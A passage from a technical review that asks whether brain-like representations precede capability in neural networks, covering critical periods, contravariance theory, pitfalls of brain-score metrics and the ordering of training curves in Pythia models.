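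The comparison also needs a control, because an early disturbance can do permanent damage for reasons that have nothing to do with brains. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that when an image classifier began training with a visual deficit resembling a cataract, and the deficit lasted too long, its final accuracy stayed lower no matter how much it trained afterwards. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found such periods even in networks without any nonlinear steps. The control network should therefore undergo a block that is equally disruptive, as judged by the immediate rise in its training loss, but does not stop its brain score from rising.

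The possible results separate the hypotheses well:

- If the blocked network becomes capable while its brain score is still low, brain-likeness is not a stepping stone.
- If its brain score recovers after the release and capability follows late, while the control becomes capable on time, brain-likeness at least speeds learning and may be necessary. A longer block would help to decide, since strict necessity predicts that capability will wait for as long as the block lasts.
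- If both the blocked network and the control fail, the experiment has found a critical period and can't distinguish between the hypotheses.

The researchers would also have to check the block with a different brain score and different recordings, because a network trained to lower one score might rearrange its activity while keeping the brain-like content.

No published study appears to have blocked and released brain-likeness in this way. In the nearest experiment, Chen and colleagues studied a feature of grammar processing in BERT. During normal training, some of the model's attention heads, which draw information from other words, come to focus on words with a direct grammatical link to the current one. This "syntactic attention" appears abruptly, and accuracy on the grammar benchmark BLiMP jumps soon afterwards. Shen and colleagues reported the same order for brain-likeness and performance.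 Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that could discourage or encourage syntactic attention, and compared the models after 100,000 steps, with three random starting points for each condition.

| Syntactic attention | Training objective (loss, lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
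| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

These results are too weak to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. Guessing gives 0.50 on BLiMP, and the model with syntactic attention permanently suppressed kept about 70 per cent of the normal model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues also note that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. Encouraging syntactic attention throughout did not improve grammar and made the model worse at its main task.

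The results depended heavily on when the block was lifted. A brief block made syntactic attention appear earlier and more strongly, but after a longer block it never made its usual jump. Lifting the block around step 6,000, when the network was partway through adopting an alternative strategy, produced the worst models. A single block-and-release experiment on brain-likeness could therefore mislead, so researchers would have to vary the length of the block. The brief block also ended well before syntactic attention normally appears, so it did not test whether a model can become good at grammar without first developing syntactic attention.

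In the same study, models with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar across random starting points, but suppressing this attention did harm performance, so the lack of a correlation among similar models doesn't rule out a causal role.

### Two predictions about what brain scores add

If brain-likeness early in training contributes to later capability, it should help to forecast that capability. Training loss, the error that training reduces, already does this, so a brain score has to add something. Researchers could train many networks, measure both quantities at an early checkpoint and fit

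$$\text{final capability}=\alpha+\beta\,(\text{early loss})+\gamma\,(\text{early brain score})+\text{error}$$

If more early brain-likeness produces more capability, γ should be positive and the brain score should improve forecasts for networks outside the fit. If the score doesn't improve those forecasts, it probably measures how far training has progressed. A positive γ could still result from a common cause of brain-likeness and capability. The test is also a poor way to detect a strict threshold, because if every network crosses it early, the remaining differences in brain-likeness may not affect capability.

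Resemblance to brains should also matter beyond resemblance to other trained networks. Networks trained on different tasks, and even on different kinds of data, have surprisingly similar representations. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, attributes this to the shared world that the data reflect. A network could therefore have a high brain score simply because it resembles well-trained networks in general. To check, researchers could measure each model's similarity to a reference set of other networks, using the same inputs and metric as for its brain score, and test whether the brain score still predicts capability after controlling for that similarity. Training a network to imitate brain activity should also improve its capabilities more than training it to imitate another good network.

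### Why hard tasks might leave no alternative

The best theoretical reason to expect brain-like representations to be necessary is the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins set out in 2024. In general, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and any two of those solutions are likely to be more alike. For example, many different networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain background, but far fewer networks of the same size can sort photographs into 1,000 categories despite changes in angle, distance and lighting. Brains recognise objects well, so an artificial network that also does this must belong to the same small set of solutions.

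Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned this into theorems. They measure hardness by counting units. A unit counts as "used" if its nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero, affects what the next layer receives during the task. Let *d* be the number of units in a layer and *m* the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can solve the task. Now take two networks that solve it, and suppose a linear translation converts one network's activity into the other's, both in this layer and in the next. Yamins and Nayebi prove that

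$$\text{share of units with an individual counterpart}\;\geq\;\frac{m}{d}$$

If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 600 of them, at least 60 per cent of one network's units each match a particular unit in the other. The proof works because the nonlinear step leaves a kink in each used unit's response. A linear translation can't remove a kink, so the two networks' kinks must coincide.

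A further theorem requires a match only at the last of the compared layers. A difference in an earlier layer would carry forward through the nonlinear steps and break that match, so the earlier layers must match too. The result holds for minimal networks, roughly those without redundant units, and for all but a vanishingly small set of parameter values. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

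We don't yet know whether real networks or brains are minimal, or whether training steers networks towards the exceptional parameter values. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a huge number of parameters doesn't rule out minimality, because minimality depends on how much of each layer's width the task uses. They also speculate that the need to save energy pushes brains towards minimality. A more basic limit is that the theorem about spreading agreement assumes the two systems already match at one end. A photo classifier and a monkey's visual cortex both recognise objects, but the cortex also has to guide the monkey's movements, so they may not be solving the same task.

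Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the principle by comparing artificial networks with each other. They trained 3,400 small recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time, on four tasks, such as holding a value in memory or tracking a position. On harder tasks, independently trained networks developed more similar internal activity, as the principle predicts, but their connection weights differed more.

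The researchers also found that wider networks were more alike than narrow ones when they held constant how strongly training reshaped the networks' features. If networks converged only because few solutions were available, wider networks should have varied more, so training must also favour some solutions over others. Similar activity did not guarantee similar abilities. Stronger feature learning made the networks' activity more alike but their responses to longer sequences less alike, which counts against treating similar representations as sufficient.

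The weak point of contravariance is that a harder task may have fewer solutions but still have several. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, argue that brains and networks may share a general-purpose basis, adapted to the regularities of natural scenes, and perform different computations on top of it. A moderate brain score might then reflect only the shared basis. They cite the recent decline in brain scores among the most accurate vision models as a sign that further gains come from solutions that aren't brain-like. Yamins and Nayebi argue against this kind of explanation, saying that a few shared features would not explain the size of the match, its link with performance, or the correspondence between successive layers and successive brain areas. Their point about layers and areas is stronger than their point about performance, because the link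 with performance has weakened in vision.

Even a perfect version of the argument would not show that the representations are a stepping stone, because the theorems describe networks that have already solved the task and don't constrain how they learned to solve it. The theorems support "necessary at the end" in the logical sense that any solution to a hard task must have certain representations, whether these came before the capability or along with it.

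The theory also affects what counts as a counterexample. Imagine two networks that compute the same 100 independent features, equally strong, but one of them has 100 copies of the first feature and a single copy of each of the others. A linear regression translates either network into the other perfectly. Their linear CKA is

$$\frac{100+99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100^2+99}}\approx 0.20$$

RSA is also sensitive to duplicates, so a capable model could be classed as "not brain-like" because it repeats some features more often than the brain does, or because the electrodes happened to sample some kinds of neuron more than others.

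## Choosing a brain score that can bear the test

Every test of the stepping-stone hypothesis compares brain scores, either between models or between checkpoints of one model. The comparison is uninformative if the score stays high when a model processes nonsense, or if it rises with something irrelevant such as layer width. Either fault can come from the metric, the brain recordings, the part of the model that researchers compare, how they split the data, or the lack of a baseline.

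### CKA scored random text about as high as real sentences

A good way to check a metric is to feed the model random tokens. The participants read or heard real sentences, so the model should then match their brain activity much less closely. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran this check on eight Pythia models and five datasets of brain responses to language. They scored trained models on the original text, trained models on random sequences of the same length, and untrained models on the original text.

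CKA gave similar scores to real and random text and ranked the untrained models above the trained ones. Linear predictivity separated real from random text most clearly, and RSA did so less well.

Part of the reason may be that ordinary CKA doesn't fall to zero for unrelated data when there are few inputs. Suppose a network's activity varies equally along *p* independent directions, the brain's varies along *q*, and the two have nothing to do with each other. With *n* inputs, linear CKA still comes out at about

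$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p}{n+p}\cdot\frac{q}{n+q}}$$

With 100 directions in each, the offset is 0.21 for 384 sentences. Bias-corrected versions of CKA remove it, and researchers can also measure it by shuffling the brain responses and recomputing the score. The random sequences were the same length as the originals, so the check could not rule out a resemblance based on length alone.

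A CKA score that compares a language model with people reading or listening is therefore weak evidence until a test shows that it drops for nonsense. The case against the 630-model study is less clear. Shen and colleagues also used CKA, but they applied it to responses to photographs and had far more data. With 24,980 responses, the offset in the example above shrinks to 0.004, although a narrow radial kernel can make it much larger. Their Pythia scores also rose during training, so CKA ranked trained models above untrained ones on those recordings.

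Researchers could easily check this directly. They could pair each brain response with the caption of a different photograph, which should reduce the score to its offset. They could also scramble the words within each caption. If scrambling barely changed the score, then the score would mostly reflect which objects the caption names.

### One model can match one dataset and miss another

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, at 16 checkpoints. It scored between 0.96 and 1.14 times the noise ceiling on fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, but between 0.01 and 0.05 on recordings of people listening to stories. Its average over five datasets was about 0.5, far from either result. A score well above 1 also suggests the estimated ceiling is too low.

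Averages can also hide changes during training. Between 3 trillion and 3.25 trillion tokens, SmolLM2's average stayed at 0.47, while its score on one dataset halved from 0.26 to 0.13 and its score on another rose from 0.55 to 0.68. In a study of which comes first, tracking only the average would miss both changes, and using a single dataset might make either one look like a trend.

The brain region should suit the capability. For a claim about grammar, a match with the language network is relevant, but a match with visual cortex probably isn't. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell and colleagues, 2025) used vision models, language models and models trained on both to predict visual activity in four people and six macaques. All of them saw the same 1,000 photographs, which also had captions. The models' success followed a very similar pattern in both species. Macaques have no language, so a language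 model can predict visual cortex without sharing anything specifically linguistic with it. This supports reading the scores of Shen and colleagues as measures of scene content, though their language models matched best outside visual cortex, in regions the macaque comparison did not cover.

Brain scores also depend on what the subject is doing during the recording. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, networks predicted IT responses better when monkeys viewed images passively than when they performed a task. The gap was larger 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image than at 70 to 100 milliseconds. Yet activity recorded during the task better predicted how accurately the monkeys responded to each image. The recordings that produce the highest brain scores may therefore be less relevant to performance, which the hypothesis is about.

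### Depth and width can raise a score by themselves

Language models' brain scores often peak in the intermediate layers. *Brain–Language Model Alignment* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2026) examines this pattern across 25 fMRI studies, and *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) reports it for three models. Someone who scores only the last layer may conclude that a model isn't brain-like because they missed a better match in an earlier layer.

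Picking each model's best layer avoids that mistake but can favour deep models. Suppose every layer has a true score of 0.10, measured with a random error of about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of 12 layers will average 0.133 and the best of 48 about 0.145. Neighbouring layers share much of their error, so the real advantage is smaller, but it still goes to the model with more layers. Höfling and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing the layer on one set of videos and reporting its score on another.

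A training study needs to fix its rule for choosing the layer in advance, because the layers of the Pythia models peaked at different times. Requiring a single layer may also be wrong. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* points out that modern networks have many more layers than the visual pathway has areas, so one brain area may correspond to several layers.

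Width causes a similar problem for linear predictivity, because wider models give the regression more inputs. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore selected 128 units from every model by comparing responses to sentences and to made-up words, the same comparison used to locate the language network in people. With the number of units held equal, model size no longer reliably predicted brain score. Researchers who don't control for width could therefore mistake a link between capability and the number of regression inputs for a link between capability and brain-likeness.

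Selecting units by what they respond to isn't neutral, however. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* tested image models by removing the units that preferred a category, such as faces, and checking how well the remaining units predicted the brain regions with the same preference. It also tested the selective units alone. The selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. Studies that select units this way should repeat the analysis with the same number of randomly chosen units, or compress every layer to the same number of dimensions.

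### Random splits let the regression recognise the topic

The larger experiment in the reading dataset that many language studies share has 384 sentences, 16 on each of 24 topics. If a researcher randomly puts 80 per cent of the sentences in the training set, then for each test sentence about accordions, an average of 12 of the other 15 accordion sentences will be in the training set. The regression can then predict responses well from the topic alone. Slow drift in the fMRI signal can also improve its predictions, because the drift makes responses to neighbouring sentences similar whatever the sentences mean.

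When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics, the trained models' raw scores halved. The lost half is not necessarily spurious, since responses to an unfamiliar topic are harder to predict even for a model that does resemble the brain. But a score from a random split can't show how much of the match would hold on new topics, and the near-perfect scores in early language studies came from random splits.

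In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues had found that with random splits of the same reading data, a feature encoding only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. They then held out contiguous stretches of text and tested simpler features. A sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for the untrained models' scores. Those two features plus word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context, also explained most of the trained models' scores. Hadidi and colleagues argued more broadly in 2025 that such confounds, including word position, can produce spurious matches.

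Position should matter because a reader responds differently to the first sentence of a passage than to the fourth, and a transformer tracks each token's position. Both systems therefore carry a position signal, and a regression will link the two.

The remedy is to fit one regression on the simple features alone and another on the simple features together with the model's activity. The model gets credit only for the difference:

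$$\Delta R^2=R^2_{\text{simple + model}}-R^2_{\text{simple}}$$

If the model alone explains 4 per cent of the variance, the simple features alone explain 3 per cent, and both together explain 4.5 per cent, then the model adds 1.5 percentage points to what the simple features explain. The simple features also account for 2.5 of the model's original 4 points.

This subtraction can go too far. Long sentences tend to be more complex, and later sentences have more context to build on, so removing length and position also removes some language processing. Subtracting word embeddings is even more doubtful, because knowing what words mean is part of understanding language and could itself be a stepping stone. Every baseline should include timing, length and position, but it should include word meaning only if the claim is about how words combine.

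### A stricter test that no model passed

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) combined many of these safeguards in a procedure called L-PACT. The main data came from three sets of brain recordings made while people followed natural language. Brain Treebank and Podcast ECoG used electrodes on or in the brain, and MEG-MASC used sensors outside the head to measure the brain's magnetic field. A model had to pass all four of the procedure's tests.

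| Test | Requirement | Results that looked positive before controls | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Beat both a simple baseline and the best control on held-out data | 35 of 414 had a positive correlation | 0 |
| Relations | Reproduce how a brain channel relates to other channels, better than the best control | 1,224 of 2,304 had a positive similarity | 0 |
| Removal | Predict matching brain signals less well after losing one feature, such as how surprising each word is | 2,710 of 4,320 had a positive drop | 0 |
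| Reliability | Come close to the match between brain recordings | 809 reached a quarter of the ceiling | 0 |

The controls included random features with as many dimensions as the model's, features that drifted over time as the model's did, and the model's own activity shifted along the recording so that it no longer lined up with the words. The shifted activity still varies over time in the same way, so if it predicts the brain as well as the original does, the words weren't responsible for the match. Jia found that a control did at least as well as the real model in all 146 final comparisons.

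Jia checked that the procedure could produce a positive result. It detected an artificial signal planted in the data and recovered basic responses to the onset of words. Brain recordings also passed the relational test when one recording run in Brain Treebank served as the model of another.

Even so, the result is weaker evidence against brain-likeness than "0 of 146" suggests. Only 8 per cent of the prediction comparisons had a positive correlation even before the controls, so in most cases the pipeline failed to find the basic match that many other studies report, and the controls had nothing to explain. The six models were also small (the largest was Qwen3-1.7B), and 134 of the 146 final comparisons came from one dataset, MEG-MASC.

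Measurement error can also make a better model lose to the best of several controls. If eight controls have equal true scores and the model's true score is higher by one standard deviation of the measurement error, the luckiest control will score about 1.4 standard deviations above its true score, so the model will usually lose. A further problem with the relational test is that its model comparisons came mainly from MEG-MASC, while the successful brain-to-brain check came from Brain Treebank. In Podcast ECoG, one person's brain failed the test as a model of another's, so it isn't fair to require a language model to pass it.

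Jia describes L-PACT as a filter for strong claims and does not conclude that language models and brains are unrelated. L-PACT's controls are more useful than its verdict for testing the stepping-stone hypothesis. For example, a researcher could apply the time-shifted control to every checkpoint and study only the part of the score that exceeds it.

### Predicting the model from the brain

Linear predictivity doesn't account for anything in the network that the regression doesn't need, and controlling for length or timing won't fix this.

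Muzellec and Kar therefore also ran the regression in the opposite direction, using neurons in macaque IT to predict the units of image-recognition networks (*Reverse Predictivity*, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026). An earlier abstract from the project, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), reports recordings from 288 sites in two monkeys. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, against varied backgrounds. They added 300 images of the same objects as outlines, drawings or other stylised forms.

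The better networks explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units poorly. By contrast, two monkeys' neurons predicted each other about equally well. Muzellec and Kar call the units that the neurons can predict "common" and the rest "unique". The common units predicted people's behaviour better than the unique units did.

Suppose a network has 100 units, and the network and the brain each explain half of the other's variance. If we add 900 units unrelated to the brain, the forward score stays near 50 per cent, because a well-regularised regression can give them little weight. But the average reverse score falls to 5 per cent, because the neurons explain half the variance in the original 100 units and none in the other 900.

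This network would therefore count as brain-like on the forward score even if all its extra capability came from the 900 new units, so forward prediction is a poor tool for finding counterexamples to "necessary at the end". It could also fail to detect that a network had moved away from brain-like solutions late in training, if the old features were still available somewhere in the network.

Reverse prediction has its own weaknesses. Neurons are noisy and the electrodes sample very few of them, so a model unit may look unique because its counterpart was never recorded. The comparison between monkeys answers much of this objection, since equally sparse and noisy recordings from one monkey were enough to predict another's neurons. But some of the units that look unique may still have counterparts in other brain areas.

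### Comparing a region's relations with other regions

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) also ask more of models than prediction. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, they argue that a model should count as brain-like when it resembles a brain as closely as one brain resembles another. This gives researchers a natural threshold instead of an arbitrary fraction of the noise ceiling.

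Höfling and colleagues compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. By linear predictivity, the best models matched or exceeded the brain-to-brain level in almost every visual region. Models with different designs, training data and goals also had statistically indistinguishable scores. When so many different models tie at the top, the score can't be used to identify which of them is more brain-like. RSA showed no such ceiling effect, so the team used it for the rest of their analysis. Linear predictivity was the best of the three metrics in the random-text check but was less useful than RSA here, so no metric is safest for every purpose.

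Höfling and colleagues then asked whether a model that matches one region also has that region's relations to the others. For brain region *r* in one person, they measured its similarity to each of *N* regions in another person and put the results in a list:

$$\alpha_r=\left[M(r,1),\,M(r,2),\,\ldots,\,M(r,N)\right]$$

Here *M* is the similarity score. They made the same kind of list for the model layer that best matched region *r* and correlated the two lists.

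Suppose V1 in one person scores 0.6 with another person's V1, 0.4 with their V4 and 0.2 with their face-sensitive region. Model A scores 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3 with the same regions, and model B scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. Both models match V1 equally well. But model A's three scores correlate perfectly with V1's, while model B's correlate at only 0.33, because model B resembles the face-sensitive region much more than V1 resembles it.

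In the real data, these patterns were highly stable from person to person, and even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models that had tied on the ordinary score differed sharply on the new one. The new criterion is still lenient because correlation ignores the size of the differences. A model scoring 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58 in the example would also get a perfect result, even though it would barely distinguish the three regions.

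Failure on this test is hard to interpret for the stepping-stone hypothesis, because nobody has shown that a model needs the brain's relations between regions to recognise objects. The test is more useful for avoiding false positives, since a model that ties with the best on linear predictivity but gets those relations wrong shouldn't count as evidence that capable models are brain-like in any strong sense.

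### A match does not identify a mechanism

A score that passed all these checks would still not show how the model and the brain produce their matching activity. Two calculators can display the same product even if one multiplies by repeated addition and the other uses logarithms. *Trading places*, an article in The Transmitter, gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves Parkinson's symptoms but also has side effects, such as headaches. An algorithm might predict the relief from the side effects, even though they don't cause it.

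*Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) presents language models as plausible models of the brain's language computations. Murphy objected in September 2026 that a match between model and brain activity does not identify the mechanism behind either.

Nastase and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a successful linear prediction shows that the model captures features of the input that the brain also encodes, but does not by itself show a similar architecture or algorithm. Their narrower claim is that the model and the brain use the same format, in which patterns of activity across many units represent sounds, grammar and meaning together, without separate symbolic rules. They regard a language model's knowledge of grammar as a dense set of learned conventions.

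The concession is hard to reconcile with the paper's broader claim about shared computations. Many different algorithms can operate on distributed patterns, so sharing the format narrows the possibilities very little. In a similar dispute over behaviour, critics say that a language model can match what people do without doing it the same way. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that different architectures can converge on similar representations, which are then good hypotheses about the brain. That is a reasonable defence of using models to generate hypotheses, but the hypotheses still need testing.

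Murphy's objection doesn't refute the stepping-stone hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns representations and doesn't require the brain and the model to compute them in the same way. But the hypothesis also requires that the matching representations help the model perform its task. No brain score can establish this, because a network can contain features it doesn't use.

### A checklist for the tests that follow

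Before comparing capability with brain-likeness, researchers should:

- choose recordings and a brain region that suit the capability, and fix the metric and the rule for selecting layers before seeing results
- compute the score for nonsense or mismatched inputs, and reject the metric if the score barely drops
- hold out whole topics, stories or stretches of recording
- give every model the same number of units or dimensions
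- subtract what timing, length and position can predict without the model
- report raw correlations and noise ceilings separately for each dataset
- predict in both directions, with another brain as the reference
- repeat the main comparison with a second metric and second dataset, and treat the result as undecided if it reverses

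## Testing which comes first during training

The strict version of the stepping-stone hypothesis predicts that brain-likeness rises before capability in every training run. Testing this requires finding when each one rises, and those times depend on how researchers measure them.

### How to compare two training curves

Researchers need checkpoints from the short period early in training when both quantities are changing. It makes sense to space the first checkpoints by doublings of the training data (128 million tokens, 256 million, 512 million and so on) and the later ones evenly. AlKhamissi and colleagues used roughly this scheme for the Pythia models. They also tested SmolLM2-360M, but its available checkpoints are 250 billion tokens apart. Brain and grammar scores had already levelled off by the first one, so the run can't show which rose first.

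The next step is to compute the brain score and the capability at every checkpoint and express each as a share of its own total rise:

$$p(t)=\frac{s(t)-s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{best}}-s_{\text{start}}}$$

Here *s*(*t*) is the score after *t* tokens, and the other two values are the untrained network's score and the best score of the run. Three markers then describe each curve:

- **Onset** is the first checkpoint after which the score stays above its starting level by more than the measurement error.
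- **Half-rise** is the point where *p* reaches 0.5.
- **Saturation** is the point where *p* reaches a high value fixed in advance, such as 0.95, and stays there.

The markers can give different orders. In the Pythia models, formal competence (knowledge of a language's rules) levelled off at about 4 billion tokens and brain scores peaked at about 8 billion, so formal competence came first if the marker is saturation. Yet AlKhamissi and colleagues describe brain-likeness as emerging before formal competence, presumably because they were referring to an earlier part of the curves.

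The noisier a measure is, the later it appears to start rising. Suppose a brain score rises by 0.10 during training and each measurement has an error of 0.02. A researcher who waits for a rise of twice the error will detect the onset only after 40 per cent of the rise has happened. The grammar benchmark BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, so its error is only about 0.002, and the same rule would detect a rise from 0.50 to 0.80 after little more than 1 per cent of it. Grammar would therefore appear to improve first even if both scores began to rise at the same time.

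Researchers should also train several copies of the model from different random starting points and report how much the time between the two curves varies. In a single run, one curve could lead the other by a checkpoint by chance.

### Pythia models gave different orders in different studies

In the eight Pythia models that AlKhamissi and colleagues examined, brain scores stayed near the untrained level until about 128 million tokens. They then climbed steeply to a peak at around 8 billion, less than 3 per cent of the way through training, and levelled off or declined. The curves were similar across models of very different sizes. As a control, the researchers used the models' responses to text to predict activity in V1. That score stayed flat throughout, so the rise in the language network doesn't reflect a general improvement in predicting brain signals.

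The researchers compared these curves with two kinds of capability. They measured formal competence with BLiMP and SyntaxGym, a similar test, and functional competence, the use of language for world knowledge and reasoning, with six benchmarks, including PIQA and two sets of school science questions. Functional competence rose later and kept growing after brain scores had levelled off. Formal competence predicted the brain-score curve significantly better than functional competence did.

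AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that formal competence "actively drives" brain-likeness early in training. This is the reverse of the stepping-stone hypothesis, and it rests on the same kind of correlational evidence. Two curves that rise at about the same time will predict each other even if neither causes the other, so the correlation can't show which one is the cause.

Next-word prediction correlated closely with the brain score only up to about 2 billion training tokens. After that the correlation weakened, as did the correlation between brain scores and how well the models' errors matched people's reading times. In SmolLM2-360M, which was trained on much more data, average functional accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.57 between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens, while formal accuracy stayed at about 0.80 and the average brain score rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. Later gains in capability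 therefore don't seem to require much additional brain-likeness, at least of the kind measured in the language network.

The SmolLM2 results also show why researchers should look at each benchmark separately before dating any rise in accuracy. At two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy on PIQA and both sets of science questions dropped to chance, then recovered. A fault in the evaluation probably caused the drop, and a similar fault in the wrong place could shift a half-rise by a whole checkpoint.

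In the conference abstract *Hierarchical Predictive Alignment in the Human Language Network*, Duan, Wang and Cai (2026) report the opposite order, with capability rising before brain-likeness. They followed Pythia-410M through 31 checkpoints and measured capability by how well the model predicted the text of English Wikipedia. Prediction reached half of its total rise at about 512 million tokens and saturated near 8 billion. Brain scores took about eight times as many tokens to reach half of their rise (around 4 billion) and about twelve times as many to saturate (closer to 100 billion).

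| Study | Brain score | Capability | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | CKA with responses to photographs; stable by about 30 billion tokens | LAMBADA and PIQA; about half of maximum at that point | Brain-likeness first |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Linear predictivity on five language datasets; peak near 8 billion | Grammar; level by about 4 billion | Depends on the marker |
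| AlKhamissi and colleagues | The same | Knowledge and reasoning; still growing late in training | Brain-likeness first |
| Duan and colleagues | Regression on three language datasets; half-rise near 4 billion | Next-word prediction; half-rise near 512 million | Capability first |

The two language studies disagree about when brain scores saturate, even though they overlap heavily. Saturation came at about 8 billion tokens in one study and near 100 billion in the other. AlKhamissi and colleagues included Pythia-410M among their models, and their five datasets included all three that Duan and colleagues used.

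The choice of brain regions probably explains part of this gap. AlKhamissi and colleagues scored the language network, which is mostly in the left hemisphere. Duan and colleagues scored 42 regions, some of them in the right hemisphere, and chose the best layer for each region at each checkpoint. They classed 23 of these regions as late, and including so many in the average delays the overall curve.

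### What can reverse the order

The **capability measure** probably matters most. Duan and colleagues used the negative logarithm of perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a guesser as uncertain as the model is. Suppose a model starts out guessing among 50,000 tokens and finishes training with a perplexity of 20. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point is

$$\sqrt{50{,}000\times 20}=1{,}000$$

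A model that has completed half of its rise is still as uncertain as someone choosing among 1,000 words, which makes it useless for nearly any purpose. It could get a long way towards that point by learning which words are common. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints and found that three simple heuristics, including a word's overall frequency, explain up to 98 per cent of the variance in models' word-level behaviour.

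Because the stepping-stone hypothesis concerns higher capabilities, the early half-rise in prediction is weak evidence against it. The half-rise does count against the broader claim that a model must become brain-like before it can improve at the task at all.

Changing the scale also moves the half-rise. On a plain perplexity scale, the same model would be halfway at about 25,000, much earlier in training. The position of a peak doesn't depend on the scale in this way, which is a reason to report more than one marker.

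The three studies may fit one sequence, in which word prediction improves first, then brain scores, then accuracy on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. If so, the studies appear to conflict only because the teams chose different capabilities. But this sequence combines different brain scores, so a proper test would track all three quantities in the same training runs, using one brain score.

The choice of brain data can also change the order. Duan and colleagues found that brain scores followed prediction most closely when people read separate sentences and least closely when they listened to stories. Scores in the left anterior temporal cortex and the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, followed prediction early, while scores in frontal regions and several right-hemisphere regions followed later or had less stable curves. These labels are partly circular, because the researchers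 used similarity to the prediction curve as one criterion for calling a region early. Performance on benchmarks of meaning and comprehension helped explain brain scores beyond training time and perplexity, most of all in right posterior temporal and right frontal regions.

During training, a model's match to brain activity can weaken in some regions while it strengthens in others. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares brain activity with the changes in a model between four successive checkpoints. The match weakened in a visual network and strengthened in language and associative networks. A researcher who scored only the visual network would conclude that learning makes the model less brain-like.

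Averaging over datasets adds a further distortion, because dividing by the noise ceiling gives the noisiest recordings the most influence. AlKhamissi and colleagues report ceilings from 0.086 for one reading experiment to 0.559 for another. A rise of 0.01 in the raw correlation adds 0.12 to the normalised score in the first experiment and 0.02 in the second, so an average curve may mostly follow the dataset with the least reliable signal.

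The metric determines how much a network has to learn before its score stops rising. In the four-input example at the start of this report, CKA was already 0.93 even though the network and the brain differed on finer distinctions. A score that responds mainly to broad groupings will level off once the network has learned them. This could make brain-likeness seem to emerge early in the 630-model study, where Shen and colleagues used CKA.

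### How a scoring rule can create a false lead

Benchmarks often give no credit for partial success, and this alone can make brain-likeness appear to come first. Imagine a test in which each answer consists of five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, a model with accuracy *q* on each token gets

$$\text{answer accuracy}=q^5$$

Suppose the brain score is simply proportional to *q*, and training ends when *q* is 0.95.

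| Accuracy per token | Brain score, share of its final value | Answer accuracy | Answer accuracy, share of its final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 53% | 0.03 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 84% | 0.33 | 42% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 0.77 | 100% |

Halfway through the rise in per-token skill, the model still gets almost every answer wrong. When the brain score has reached 84 per cent of its final value, answer accuracy has reached only 42 per cent. The example contains only one skill, which improves smoothly, so the delay comes entirely from the scoring rule. On a plot, however, brain-likeness would seem to help produce a capability that arrives later.

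Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold. If a benchmark is scored by which of two answers the model gives the higher probability, the model gets no credit while the correct answer's relative probability climbs from 0.10 to 0.45, then full credit once it passes 0.50. Averaging over many questions smooths the jump but doesn't remove the delay if the model crosses the threshold late on most of them. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why brain-likeness appeared before formal competence in their data.

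To address this, researchers can measure the same capability with both accuracy and a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives to each correct token or the gap between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers. If brain-likeness rises before accuracy but not before the smoother measure, its lead is an artefact of scoring. If it rises before both, the result is harder to dismiss. Shen and colleagues compared brain scores with accuracy on LAMBADA and PIQA, both of which are susceptible to this artefact.

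### What a Granger test adds, and where it fails

A Granger test replaces thresholds with forecasts. To find out whether past brain-likeness *B* helps to forecast capability *C*, a researcher chooses how many earlier checkpoints, *k*, the forecast may use, and fits a regression on the capability's own past:

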